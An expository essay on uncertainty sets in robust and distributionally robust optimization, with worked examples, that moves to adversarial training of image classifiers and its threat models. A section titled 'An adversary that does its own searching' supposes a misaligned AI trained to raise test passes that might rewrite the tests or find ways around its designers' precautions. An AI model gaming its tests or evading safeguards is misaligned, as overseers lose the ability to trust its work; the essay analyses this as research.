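# Uncertainty sets in robust optimization and the unbounded adversary in AI alignment

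## What has to be specified before a worst case can be computed?

Robust optimization is a way to choose the decision whose worst outcome is the least bad when some of the numbers in a problem are uncertain. Before the calculation can start, somebody has to specify the uncertainty set, which is the collection of values the uncertain numbers may take. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many arguments in that field also rely on a worst case, in which a capable system pursues some other goal and finds ways around its designers' precautions, but the people making these arguments seldom define an uncertainty set.

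### Why small errors in the data matter

A linear program is an optimization problem whose costs and constraints are all linear, and it is normally solved as if every number in it were exact. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski show how much can go wrong as a result, using one constraint from PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints in the NETLIB test library. The constraint has coefficients like −15.79081. Such numbers usually describe a technological process or a forecast, and nobody could know them to seven digits. They assume the coefficients are accurate to 0.1%.

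With the printed coefficients, the computed optimum for PILOT4 satisfied the constraint exactly. With the least favourable errors inside the 0.1% margin, it missed the required value by as much as 450% of that value. In 1,000 random draws from the same margin, the constraint failed about half the time, and the average violation was 125%. PILOT4 was an extreme case, but errors of only 0.01% broke some constraint by more than 50% in 13 of 90 NETLIB problems.

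Robust solutions removed the trouble, and at the 0.1% level they worsened the objective by less than 1% on every problem. That loss depends on the 0.1% figure, which came from the authors' judgement about how accurate such data tend to be, not from PILOT4 itself.

### The min-max problem

Write x for the decision and u for the unknown quantity. The loss f(x, u) is the harm that follows if the decision is x and the unknown turns out to be u. The uncertainty set U holds every value of u that the calculation will take into account. The robust problem is then

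min over x of ( max over u in U of f(x, u) ).

The inner part of the expression gives the worst case of a fixed decision x, which is the largest loss that any u in U can cause. The outer part then selects the available decision with the smallest worst case. Because the decision-maker commits to x before u is known, textbooks often describe the problem as a game in which an opponent sees x and then picks the most damaging u in U. The opponent is a device of calculation and does not stand for a real adversary in cases like PILOT4, where nobody chose the errors in the coefficients to hurt the user.

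An example with two options shows how much the worst case depends on U. Let u measure how badly conditions turn out, for instance the size of a supply shortage, with u = 0 meaning that everything goes to plan. Option A has a payoff of 10 − 8u and option B has a payoff of 4 − u, so A is better when everything goes to plan, but its payoff falls faster as u rises. The example uses payoffs because they are easier to read than losses. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so the option with the largest guaranteed payoff also has the smallest maximum loss. Let U contain every u from 0 up to some number s, the size of the set. Both payoffs fall as u rises, so the worst case for either option is u = s, where A's payoff is 10 − 8s and B's is 4 − s.

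| Uncertainty set for u | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | A |
| 0 to 6/7 | 22/7 | 22/7 | either |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 0 upward, no limit | minus infinity | minus infinity | undetermined |
| 0 upward, no limit, but no payoff below −100 | −100 | −100 | either |

The choice changes from A to B at s = 6/7, where 10 − 8s equals 4 − s. Every row of the table has the same options and the same rule for choosing between them. Someone who thinks the shortage cannot exceed 0.5 should take A, while someone who allows for a shortage of 1 should take B. Which of them has the better view of shortages cannot be determined from the arithmetic.

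The fourth row removes the limit on u. A large enough shortage pushes both options below any given payoff, so both worst cases are minus infinity and the rule cannot rank them. Putting a floor of −100 under the payoffs, on the ground that nobody can lose more than they have, makes the worst cases finite but equal, so the rule is indifferent between the fragile option, A, and the sturdier one, B. Yet A reaches −100 at a shortage of 13.75 and B only at 104, so a modeller willing to say that u will never exceed 50 would still have a clear reason to choose B.

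The missing limit also matters in the procedure for finding a worst case. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) recommends the adversarial approach for problems that have no convenient algebraic reformulation. This approach starts with a short list of scenarios, perhaps only the expected one, and finds the best decision for that list. It then searches U for a scenario in which that decision does worse than in any on the list, adds it and solves again, until the search finds none. In the example with s = 1, the list starts with u = 0, where A is best, with a payoff of 10 against B's 4. The search finds u = 1, where A's payoff is only 2. With both scenarios on the list, B is best because its worst payoff is 3. No u in the set is worse for B, so the procedure stops.

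Now suppose u has no upper limit. Once the list contains a shortage above 6/7, every round returns B, and the search then finds a larger shortage that lowers B's guaranteed payoff further, so the procedure never meets its stopping condition.

Unbounded sets turn up in practice, sometimes by accident. Gorissen and colleagues discuss a set that Bandi and Bertsimas built from the central limit theorem, which restricts the sum of several uncertain quantities but not each quantity separately. One quantity can therefore grow without limit while another decreases to compensate. Gorissen and colleagues warn that the robust problem may become intractable or have only trivial solutions, and suggest, among other remedies, adding lower and upper limits for each quantity.

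### Who chooses the set, and what the guarantee covers

The modeller must first choose the uncertainty set. Gorissen and colleagues write that it "has to be specified by the user", and Wang, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, also describe defining the set first and then hedging against the worst case inside it. As a rough rule, according to Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, a bigger set lowers both the return an investor can plan for and the probability of losing money. Methods for choosing the size, many of them statistical, make up a large part of the field.

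The calculation guarantees only that if the true u lies in U, the loss will not exceed the worst case it found. Ben-Tal and colleagues make this condition an explicit assumption of the method, under which the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when, the actual data is within the prespecified uncertainty set". In the example, a modeller who sets s = 0.5 chooses A, with a guaranteed payoff of 6. If the shortage turns out to be 2, A's payoff is −6. The calculation was still correct and the guarantee still holds, because it did not cover a shortage of 2.

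A set can also be too large to be useful. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) point out in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that although the robust guarantee is the best possible by construction, it becomes vacuous when even the best decision has a very large worst-case cost. With s = 1,000 and no floor, B guarantees a payoff of −996, which is far better than A's −7,990, but few people would plan around it. The modeller therefore needs a set wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to give a useful guarantee, and there may well be no such set.

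### Sets of probability distributions

The uncertain thing can be a probability distribution rather than a number. Stochastic programming, an older approach that Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, gives u a probability distribution and minimizes the expected loss, but people rarely know the distribution. Bertsimas and colleagues tested how much this can matter, using ten groups of assets and 300 months of past returns. They computed portfolios that were exactly optimal if the past returns were the true distribution, and compared them with several robust portfolios. On the original data the exact portfolios did better, though often only slightly. When they altered each return at random by up to 2%, at least one of the robust approaches beat the exact portfolios in every comparison. They presented a single random trial, which they call typical.

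In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the modeller specifies a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the decision with the best expected result under the worst distribution in that set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

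In the two-option example, suppose the modeller is sure that the shortage never exceeds 1 and averages no more than 0.5. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution that meets both limits. Because the payoffs fall linearly with the shortage u, the expected payoff depends only on the average shortage, and the worst distributions are those that average exactly 0.5. Under these, A's expected payoff is 6 and B's is 3.5, so DRO selects A. Plain robust optimization over the range from 0 to 1 selects B. Which choice is right depends on whether the modeller really knows the limit on the average.

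Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) includes ordinary robust optimization as a special case. If the ambiguity set contains every distribution on the uncertainty set U, including those that put all the probability on a single bad value, the worst expected loss equals the worst loss, and the two methods solve the same problem. If the ambiguity set contains only one distribution, DRO becomes a stochastic program. Modellers often work between these extremes with an ambiguity ball, which contains all distributions within a given distance of an estimated one. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

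Whether an uncertainty set gives a finite worst case depends on the loss as well as on the set, so a ball of finite radius is not always enough. Kurtz and van Parys consider where to place a service hub for customers whose frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. If the ball has radius r, a small fraction r/D of the customers can move a distance D away. The Wasserstein distance is then r/D times D, or r, so the new distribution is still inside the ball however large D is. The added frustration is roughly r/D times D squared, or rD, which grows without limit as D does. Kurtz and van Parys conclude that the robust version of this problem is useful only if the region where customers can live is itself bounded. In the two-option example the worst case is finite, because moving within a ball of radius r can raise the average shortage by at most r.

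### Average case and worst case

An average-case evaluation weights each outcome by its probability, so many good results can make up for a rare bad one. A worst-case evaluation uses only the most harmful member of the set. If every shortage between 0 and 1 is equally likely, A's average payoff is 6 and B's is 3.5, but B's worst payoff is 3 and A's is 2. Computing the average requires a probability distribution, while computing the worst case requires only the set. Kuhn and colleagues note that the worst-case rule can be too conservative for practical use because it treats all values in the set alike. In defense of the worst case, Ben-Tal and colleagues argue, in effect, that an average means most to someone who faces the same gamble many times. A regular lottery player takes part in hundreds of draws and can appeal to the law of large numbers. A future pensioner goes through the "pension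 fund lottery" only once, so a good average may be little comfort to him.

### An adversary that does its own searching

A misaligned optimizer is an AI system that searches effectively for ways to reach a goal its designers did not intend. Suppose a company wants a system to repair faulty software, and trains it to increase the number of automated tests the software passes. A system that has come to aim at the number itself might repair the faults, rewrite the tests, or do something nobody at the company thought to forbid. In the notation above, the decision x would be the company's choice of training method and safeguards, the unknown u would be what the system then does, and f(x, u) would be the resulting harm. In robust optimization, the modeller chooses U first, and the search for the worst u is a calculation confined to that set. A misaligned optimizer carries out its own search in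 the world, and its options are not limited to those the company listed. The modeller could give the shortage in the example a size s because someone could judge how large shortages get, but it is unclear what set U would contain everything a misaligned optimizer might do.

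## How is the uncertainty set chosen, and what happens when reality falls outside it?

Modellers usually build an uncertainty set from existing information, such as the known precision of an instrument or a record of past demand. They add assumptions about how the unknown quantities behave, and the set's shape reflects those assumptions.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

The oldest uncertainty set is the box, which Zhu and Bertsimas (2025), in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization*, trace to a 1973 paper by Soyster. Each uncertain number gets its own interval, and in the worst case they all take their worst values at once. If a construction project has 100 cost items, and each can miss its estimate by up to 1 million dollars in either direction, the box puts the worst total overrun at 100 million dollars. Kuhn and colleagues write that researchers then neglected Soyster's idea for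 a long time, returning to it in the late 1990s.

In 1999 Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used an ellipsoid, which limits the sum of the squared errors, so if a few errors are large the others must be small. In 2004 Bertsimas and Sim proposed the budget set, which keeps an interval for each number but also caps the sum of the absolute errors at a chosen value Γ. With Γ = 30, the worst case for the project has 30 items overrunning by the full million while the other 70 come in on estimate. A linear program made robust with the budget set stays linear because the set involves only absolute values, whereas the ellipsoid's squares require a somewhat harder kind of program.

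Both shapes come with a bound on the probability of failure if the p errors are independent, average zero and never exceed 1 in size. Zhu and Bertsimas state that a plan that satisfies a constraint for every error in the budget set will violate it in reality with probability at most exp(−Γ²/(2p)). For an ellipsoid of radius ρ, cut off at the edges of the box, the bound is exp(−ρ²/2). A modeller who accepts a 1% chance of costs exceeding the reserve therefore needs Γ of about 30.3 for the 100 cost items, or ρ of about 3.03. Either choice lowers the reserve from 100 million to about 30 million.

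The saving depends on the errors being independent. Suppose all 100 costs follow the price of steel, so that either every item overruns by a million or every item comes in a million under, with equal probability. Each error still averages zero and stays within its interval, but the total overrun is 100 million half the time, so the reserve of 30 million fails with probability 50% instead of the 1% the modeller calculated.

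The modeller in this example deliberately left out the case in which every item overruns. Zhu and Bertsimas write that a well-chosen set should generally not contain every possible value, because the result would be too conservative.

### Sets built from moments

A moment set contains every probability distribution that agrees with a few summary figures, such as the mean and variance of demand in Scarf's newsvendor problem. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate such a set with Chebyshev's inequality, which they interpret as the solution of a DRO problem. Under any distribution with a given mean and variance, a quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². At ten standard deviations the bound is 1%, while a normal distribution gives a probability of about 10⁻²³. The distribution that reaches 1% puts 99% of the probability on the mean and 0.5% on each of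 two points ten standard deviations away. The set includes this distribution even though hardly any real quantity behaves like it.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that moment sets rest on the "curious assumption" that the modeller knows some moments exactly and nothing else about the distribution. Data provide more information than a mean and a variance, and a modeller without data does not know even those.

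Delage and Ye's 2010 version deals with part of this objection by treating the moments as estimates. It requires the true mean to lie near the estimated mean, within a tolerance γ₁, and it limits the average squared distance from the estimated mean to γ₂ times the estimated variance. If demand has an estimated mean of 100 and an estimated standard deviation of 20, then setting γ₁ = 0.04 and γ₂ = 1.5 lets the true mean lie anywhere from 96 to 104 and the average squared distance from 100 reach 600 instead of 400. The largest possible probability that demand differs from 100 by at least 100 then rises from 4% to 6%. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Delage and Ye showed how to choose the two tolerances from a sample so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

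More data make the estimated moments more accurate, but very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes some distributions that a long data record would rule out. Kuhn and colleagues give this as the reason for the shift, beginning about 2013, to balls around a nominal distribution, which is the modeller's best estimate and often just the observed frequencies. Moment sets are still used, and are standard building blocks alongside divergence balls and Wasserstein balls in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026).

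### The Kullback-Leibler ball

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution P departs from the nominal distribution P₀. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under P₀. The KL ball of radius r contains every P whose divergence from P₀ is at most r.

Searching through all these distributions directly would be hard, but the problem has a dual form with a single unknown, λ:

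worst expected loss = minimum over λ > 0 of ( λr + λ log E₀[exp(f/λ)] ).

Here f is the loss and E₀ is the average under the nominal distribution P₀. The formula follows from a result of Donsker and Varadhan, reproduced by Kuhn and colleagues, which implies that for any function g, the average of g under P is at most the divergence of P from P₀ plus log E₀[exp(g)]. Substituting g = f/λ and multiplying by λ shows that the right-hand side of the formula is an upper bound on the expected loss for every λ, because the divergence is at most r inside the ball. The best λ makes the bound exact.

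Suppose a loss of 100 has a nominal probability of 1%, and otherwise nothing is lost, so the nominal expected loss is 1. With a radius of r = 0.05, λ = 100 gives an upper limit of 6.7 on the expected loss, and λ = 20 gives 19.1. The lowest limit, about 5.5, comes at λ of roughly 57. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(f/λ), where f is the loss, and then rescales so that the total is 1. For the bad outcome the factor is about 5.8, which raises its probability from 1% to about 5.5% after rescaling. If the radius reaches about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, the ball includes the distribution in which the loss is certain, and the worst-case expected loss is 100.

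With the radius still at 0.05, a loss with a nominal probability of one in a thousand has a worst-case probability of about 2.3%. At one in a million, the worst case is still about 0.64%, more than six thousand times the nominal figure. At exactly zero, it remains zero, because a distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with nominal probability zero has infinite divergence and lies outside every KL ball, however large its radius. The worst case therefore depends heavily on whether the modeller entered a tiny probability or zero. When the nominal distribution consists of observed frequencies, every outcome that has not yet been observed has probability zero.

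Swapping the two distributions in the definition gives a different ball, which Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set. This one does allow events with nominal probability zero. At radius 0.05, up to 4.9% of the probability can move to such an event, and Gao and Kleywegt point out that this amount does not depend on how extreme the event is. The worst-case expected loss is therefore unbounded if the possible loss is unbounded.

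### The Wasserstein ball

Wasserstein balls also allow unseen events, but the probability they allow depends on the event's distance, since at most a fraction r/D of the probability can move a distance D. The table gives the largest probability that each kind of ball allows an event at radius 0.05, when all the remaining nominal probability is on a single ordinary outcome. A radius of 0.05 means something different in each of the three rows, so the useful comparison is within each row.

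| Ball of radius 0.05 | Nominal probability 1%, distance 1 | Nominal probability 0, distance 1 | Nominal probability 0, distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Likelihood (KL reversed) | 7.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Wasserstein | 6% | 5% | 0.5% |

To use the Wasserstein distance, someone has to choose the distances between outcomes. This is easy in one of Gao and Kleywegt's examples, where the outcomes are grey levels in a picture. A poor camera loses contrast, so the recorded histogram of grey levels is a squeezed version of the true one. In KL divergence the true histogram is 5.05 away from the recorded one, while the histogram of a picture far too dark to show much detail is only 2.33 away. Any KL ball around the recorded histogram that includes the true one must therefore include the dark one too. In Wasserstein distance the true histogram is 30.7 away and the dark one 84.0,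 so a ball can include the true one and leave out the dark one. KL divergence compares the probabilities at each grey level separately and does not account for the fact that level 100 looks almost the same as level 101. Grey levels have a natural order, but it is much less obvious what the distance should be between events of different kinds, such as a strike and a flood.

Wasserstein balls have a dual formula too, which Gao and Kleywegt prove under very general conditions:

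worst expected loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of ( λrᵖ + E₀[ max over u of ( f(u) − λ·d(u, u₀)ᵖ ) ] ).

The outcome u₀ is drawn from the nominal distribution, d is the distance, and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance, which was 1 in the table. λ sets a penalty for moving probability, and each nominal outcome moves to the place where the loss minus this penalty is greatest. If the loss grows faster than dᵖ, it eventually outgrows the penalty for any λ, and the worst case is infinite. This happened with the service hub, whose customers become frustrated in proportion to the square of their distance. With p = 2 the same problem has a finite answer. If all the customers nominally live at the hub, the worst average frustration in a ball of radius r is r². The share of customers who can move a distance D falls from r/D with p = 1 to r²/D² with p = 2, so the modeller has in effect assumed that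 distant moves are rarer.

When p = 1 and the loss rises by at most L for each unit of distance, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case expected loss is at most the nominal expected loss plus L times r. In the earlier two-option example, this lowers the expected payoff by 8r for the fragile option, A, and by r for the sturdier option, B.

### Setting the radius from data

A Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains only the observed frequencies. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), the method becomes ordinary robust optimization once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possible outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that, as the radius grows towards infinity, the best portfolio divides the money equally among all available assets, so the data no longer influence the decision.

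Between these ends, the standard approach makes the radius as large as the likely error of the estimate. Kurtz and van Parys give the simplest case, estimating a mean from N independent observations whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that the sample average misses the true mean by more than γ is at most 2·exp(−Nγ²/(2σ²)). With σ = 20 and 400 observations, a margin of about 2.7 gives 95% confidence and a margin of about 3.3 gives 99%. To halve the margin, the modeller needs four times as many observations.

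The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, the true cost of the robust decision will not exceed its computed worst case. The probability refers to the sample, so the set may miss the truth in up to one sample in twenty, and the modeller cannot know whether theirs is one of these. Kurtz and van Parys stress that the guarantee covers only one confidence level. If the error is larger than the radius, the method does not limit the cost. Some safety-critical fields use more than one level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires assessments at three levels of probability, and NASA encourages analysts to report a whole curve of exceedance probabilities.

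Even the single level depends on the quality of the data. If a fraction ε of the records is corrupt, the best possible margin is of the order of σ(√ε + √(log(2/δ)/N)), where δ is the accepted chance of error. Only the second term shrinks as N grows, so with 1% of the records corrupt and σ = 20, a margin of about 2 remains, apart from constant factors, however much data the modeller collects. In practice nobody knows ε exactly. The problem is worse for the predictions of modern machine-learning systems. Kurtz and van Parys call many of these predictions "wild" because they are often accurate, but the provable limits on their errors are too loose to give a useful set.

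An uncertainty set does not have to contain the true distribution for the cost guarantee to hold. Wang and colleagues point out that a KL ball around observed frequencies can never contain a continuous distribution, whatever its radius, so a modeller who required the set to contain the truth could never use one for a quantity such as temperature. A Wasserstein ball's radius has to grow with the number of uncertain quantities if the ball is to contain the truth. Statisticians have nevertheless proved guarantees for divergence balls by bounding the cost directly. Kuhn and colleagues report that, for likelihood balls of fixed radius r, the chance that the true expected loss exceeds the computed worst case shrinks roughly like e^(−rN) as the sample size N grows. With r = 0.05 and 100 observations, that would be about 0.7%.

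Wang and colleagues take this idea further with an algorithm that adjusts the set's size and shape to improve the average result over a family of similar decision problems, while keeping the risk of violated constraints below a limit. In their portfolio and inventory experiments, these sets gave better results than conventional ones. However, a set fitted to one family of problems has no guarantee for a different family.

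### Plans that adapt and then fail

Zhu and Bertsimas show with a small example that a more sophisticated plan can fail worse when reality falls outside its uncertainty set. A producer expects 2 units of renewable power in each of two periods and must commit it to two uses that earn 1 per unit. If the power falls short, the producer can import from the grid for 100 per unit. The uncertainty set lets the supply differ from the forecast by up to 1 unit in each period, and by at most 1 unit in total over both periods.

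A fixed plan must be safe in each period separately, so it commits 1 unit per period and earns 2. An adaptive plan adjusts the second use to the supply that arrives, and because the total miss cannot exceed 1 inside the set, it guarantees 3 there. If supply in the first period falls 1.5 units below forecast, which is outside the set, the fixed plan needs half a unit of expensive imports, but the producer can still carry it out. The adaptive plan requires sending −0.5 units to the second use, which is impossible.

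Zhu and Bertsimas compare this to overfitting, where a flexible model fits its training data closely and does badly on new data. They recommend different set sizes for different constraints. A constraint that the producer must never break, such as the ban on negative flows, gets a set that covers everything that can happen. If that set allows a miss of 2 units, the plan can divide the adjustment equally between the two uses and still guarantee 3. The remedy works here because supply cannot fall below zero, so the miss cannot exceed 2 units. The evidence is a single two-period example, which does not establish how often adaptive plans fail like this in practice. The advice to test plans on scenarios outside the set that produced them takes little effort to follow.

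### A target in place of a radius

In robust satisficing, the modeller chooses a target for an acceptable result instead of a set size. In the version that Kurtz and van Parys attribute to Long and colleagues, the cost may exceed the target by at most α times the distance between the prediction and the truth, and the method selects the decision with the smallest α. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, call the corresponding rate for payoffs the fragility of a decision. Calculating fragility requires no assumption about the size of the disturbance because the calculation covers every possible one.

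Suppose the shortage u has no upper limit in the two-option example, where the payoffs are 10 − 8u for A and 4 − u for B. With a target of 4, B's payoff falls below the target by 1 for each unit of shortage, so its fragility is 1. A starts above the target but eventually loses 8 for each unit, so its fragility is 8. The method therefore selects B, whereas the ordinary robust rule could not rank the two options without a limit on u. With a target of 5, B fails even when there is no shortage, so the method selects A. The choice now depends on the target, as it previously depended on the size of the set.

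Saday and colleagues argue that experts can set a target more easily than a radius. In their experiments, which include a diabetes treatment simulator, their methods reached the target more reliably than robust optimization did, particularly when the robust methods used the wrong uncertainty set. The comparison somewhat favours their methods, since they are designed to reach the target.

Kurtz and van Parys are more critical, proving that under common convexity conditions there is always a satisficing solution that is also the robust solution for some radius. In their hub problem, a target 4% above the best nominal cost produced the same location as a radius of 0.1, so the modeller had still chosen a radius indirectly. When the loss grows faster than the distance and the outcomes are unbounded, no finite α exists and the method has no solution. Saday and colleagues meet a similar difficulty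 when an adversary chooses the disturbance. If it could choose any disturbance, it could always force the worst result, and they call that problem "hopeless". They therefore assume that the adversary has a limited budget in each round, although the decision-maker does not need to know its size.

### A guarantee for every size

Another approach, which Savage proposed in 1951, is to minimize the largest regret, the gap between the cost of a decision and the lowest cost achievable with hindsight. Kurtz and van Parys show that the largest regret can be finite even when the worst-case cost is infinite. In the hub problem with an unlimited region, the worst regret within a ball of radius r is at most r². But the location that minimizes it is the one the modeller would choose by trusting the prediction completely, so minimizing regret provides no protection here.

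Their own method, globalized adversarial regret optimization, instead compares a decision's worst-case cost at each set size with the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could achieve at that size. It then selects the decision whose largest gap over all sizes is smallest. In the two-option example, the best guaranteed payoff at size s is 10 − 8s up to s = 6/7, and 4 − s beyond that. Option B's largest gap is 6, at s = 0. Option A's gap is zero up to 6/7 and then grows as 7s − 6. If the modeller considers sizes up to 1, A's largest gap is 1, and the method selects A. For any range that extends past 12/7, including one with no upper end, it selects B because A's largest gap exceeds 6.

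This only compares the options, and the result can still be terrible, as it is for B at a shortage of 1,000. At any single confidence level, the method's guarantee is also weaker than that of an ordinary robust decision tuned to that level.

A small gap does not always exist, either. Kurtz and van Parys consider a hub at position μ on a line that extends endlessly in one direction, with all the customers predicted to live at the starting point. The gap at radius γ is (μ − γ)², which grows without limit as γ does, wherever the hub is. They recover a finite guarantee by letting the permitted gap grow with the radius, for instance in proportion to (1 + γ)². The gap then stays small when prediction errors are small but can be large when they are large. The modeller chooses how fast the permitted gap may grow.

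## What happened when machine learning adopted bounded adversaries?

Machine learning took up the min-max problem because of a weakness in image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to the pixels of a correctly labelled picture, usually invisible to people, could make a leading classifier give it a different label. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an adversarial example. The opponent in the PILOT4 calculation was only a mathematical device, but a person could really send such a picture to a classifier, so the uncertainty set became a claim about what an attacker can do.

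### Training against the worst small change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the defense as a problem in robust optimization:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The decision θ is all of a neural network's parameters. The picture is x, its correct label is y, and δ is the change an attacker makes to the pixels. The loss L is large when the network gives the changed picture a wrong label, and E is the average over pictures. The uncertainty set S lets each pixel change by at most ε in either direction, so it is the box from the previous section, with one interval per pixel. If 0 is black and 1 is white, ε has a natural upper limit of 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel by that much can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

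The formula finds the worst change for each picture and then averages the resulting losses. Unlike a Wasserstein ball, it sets the same small limit on how much each picture can change.

The worst case in a box is easy to find for a linear constraint, but a neural network's loss has many separate peaks inside the box. Mądry and colleagues look for a high one using projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the box and calculates, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, returns any pixel that has left its interval to the edge, and repeats. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture and moves on to the next ones. This method, known as adversarial training, alternates between finding a damaging case and improving the decision against it, like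 the adversarial approach that Gorissen and colleagues recommend.

The search can miss the highest loss, so it gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the losses it reached were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses.

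They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network and test | MNIST (ε = 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1) | CIFAR-10 (ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered pictures | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

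The accuracy of the ordinary MNIST network fell to 6.4% under a simpler, one-step attack, so 89.3% was a large gain. The CIFAR-10 network lost almost 8 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures and still failed more than half the time under attack. Networks that were too small gave every picture the same label after this training. The MNIST network's accuracy also dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, the edge of the set.

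These accuracies are from 2017 and do not show how well later networks perform. However, in *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count resistance to small bounded changes among the problems that "remain largely unsolved to this day".

### The missing attacker

A threat model specifies what an adversary can do, what it knows and what counts as its success. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), a group based mostly at Google Brain, examined the threat model behind this work. Under the common rules they inferred from well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small distance, usually because the change should be hard to notice. They objected to this threat model because they could find no real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their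 changes undetectable.

Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture because the viewers do not mind. A spammer can create an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Pixel-by-pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change, but the measured distance is usually large.

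Gilmer and colleagues then attacked an MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within the perturbation limit it was trained to withstand. They altered only background pixels, which left the digit readable, and the network misclassified every image. A cruder change, which required no information about the network, caused an error after a median of six attempts.

Their simplest attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defenses make this easier because they raise the error rate on such pictures. In the CIFAR-10 results above, that rate rises from 4.8% to 12.7%, so the attacker needs about 8 attempts on average instead of about 21. Whether a defense is still worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust model was better than an undefended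 one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Justifying the robust model therefore requires estimating the probability of an attack, which the min-max formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the precise set made possible

Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors were among the people who proposed the small-change problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, they intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, not as a description of real attacks, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 critique.

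Evaluation was easy because every picture in the set had a known correct answer. A picture very close to a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a program can check whether the classifier has failed without asking a person. A failure predicate is a rule that determines whether any given behaviour counts as a failure, and here the limit on distance both constrained the attacker and supplied the predicate. Rando and colleagues add that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that the shared rules let researchers compare methods numerically.

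Those rules also helped researchers find mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defenses that other researchers later showed to be weaker than reported. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that most proposed defenses are quickly shown to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. Part of the reason is that finding the exact worst case inside the set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. A defense can therefore look strong because its designers searched badly. The repeated refutations made Gilmer and colleagues uneasy about relying on this one measure. The refutations can also count in its favour, because defenders and critics agreed on which changes the rules allowed, so finding a successful one settled the matter.

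The hope that solutions would carry over is harder to defend. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues judged that the best methods optimized the robustness measure directly and did not seem to generalize to other threat models.

### Attacks held back from training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well protection against one kind of attack carried over to others. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet photographs, each against one of eight kinds of attack at a particular strength. Their benchmark holds back six kinds of attack from training, including simulated fog, simulated snow and image warping. For each attack, a network's score compares its accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by training directly against that attack, so 100 means that it did as well as networks trained against it. The table shows some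 of the networks trained against small changes to each pixel.

| Largest pixel change in training (out of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against small pixel changes | Average score against the six held-back attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

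Some training against the wrong set was much better than none, since the average score against the held-back attacks tripled between the first row and the third. But when Kang and colleagues enlarged the set from 4 to 16, the score against small pixel changes rose by 17 points while the average against the held-back attacks fell by almost 5. A modeller who looked only at the attack used in training would have chosen the larger set. The shape of the set also mattered. Training against a limit on the sum of the squared changes, the idea behind the ellipsoid, raised the average to 50.7.

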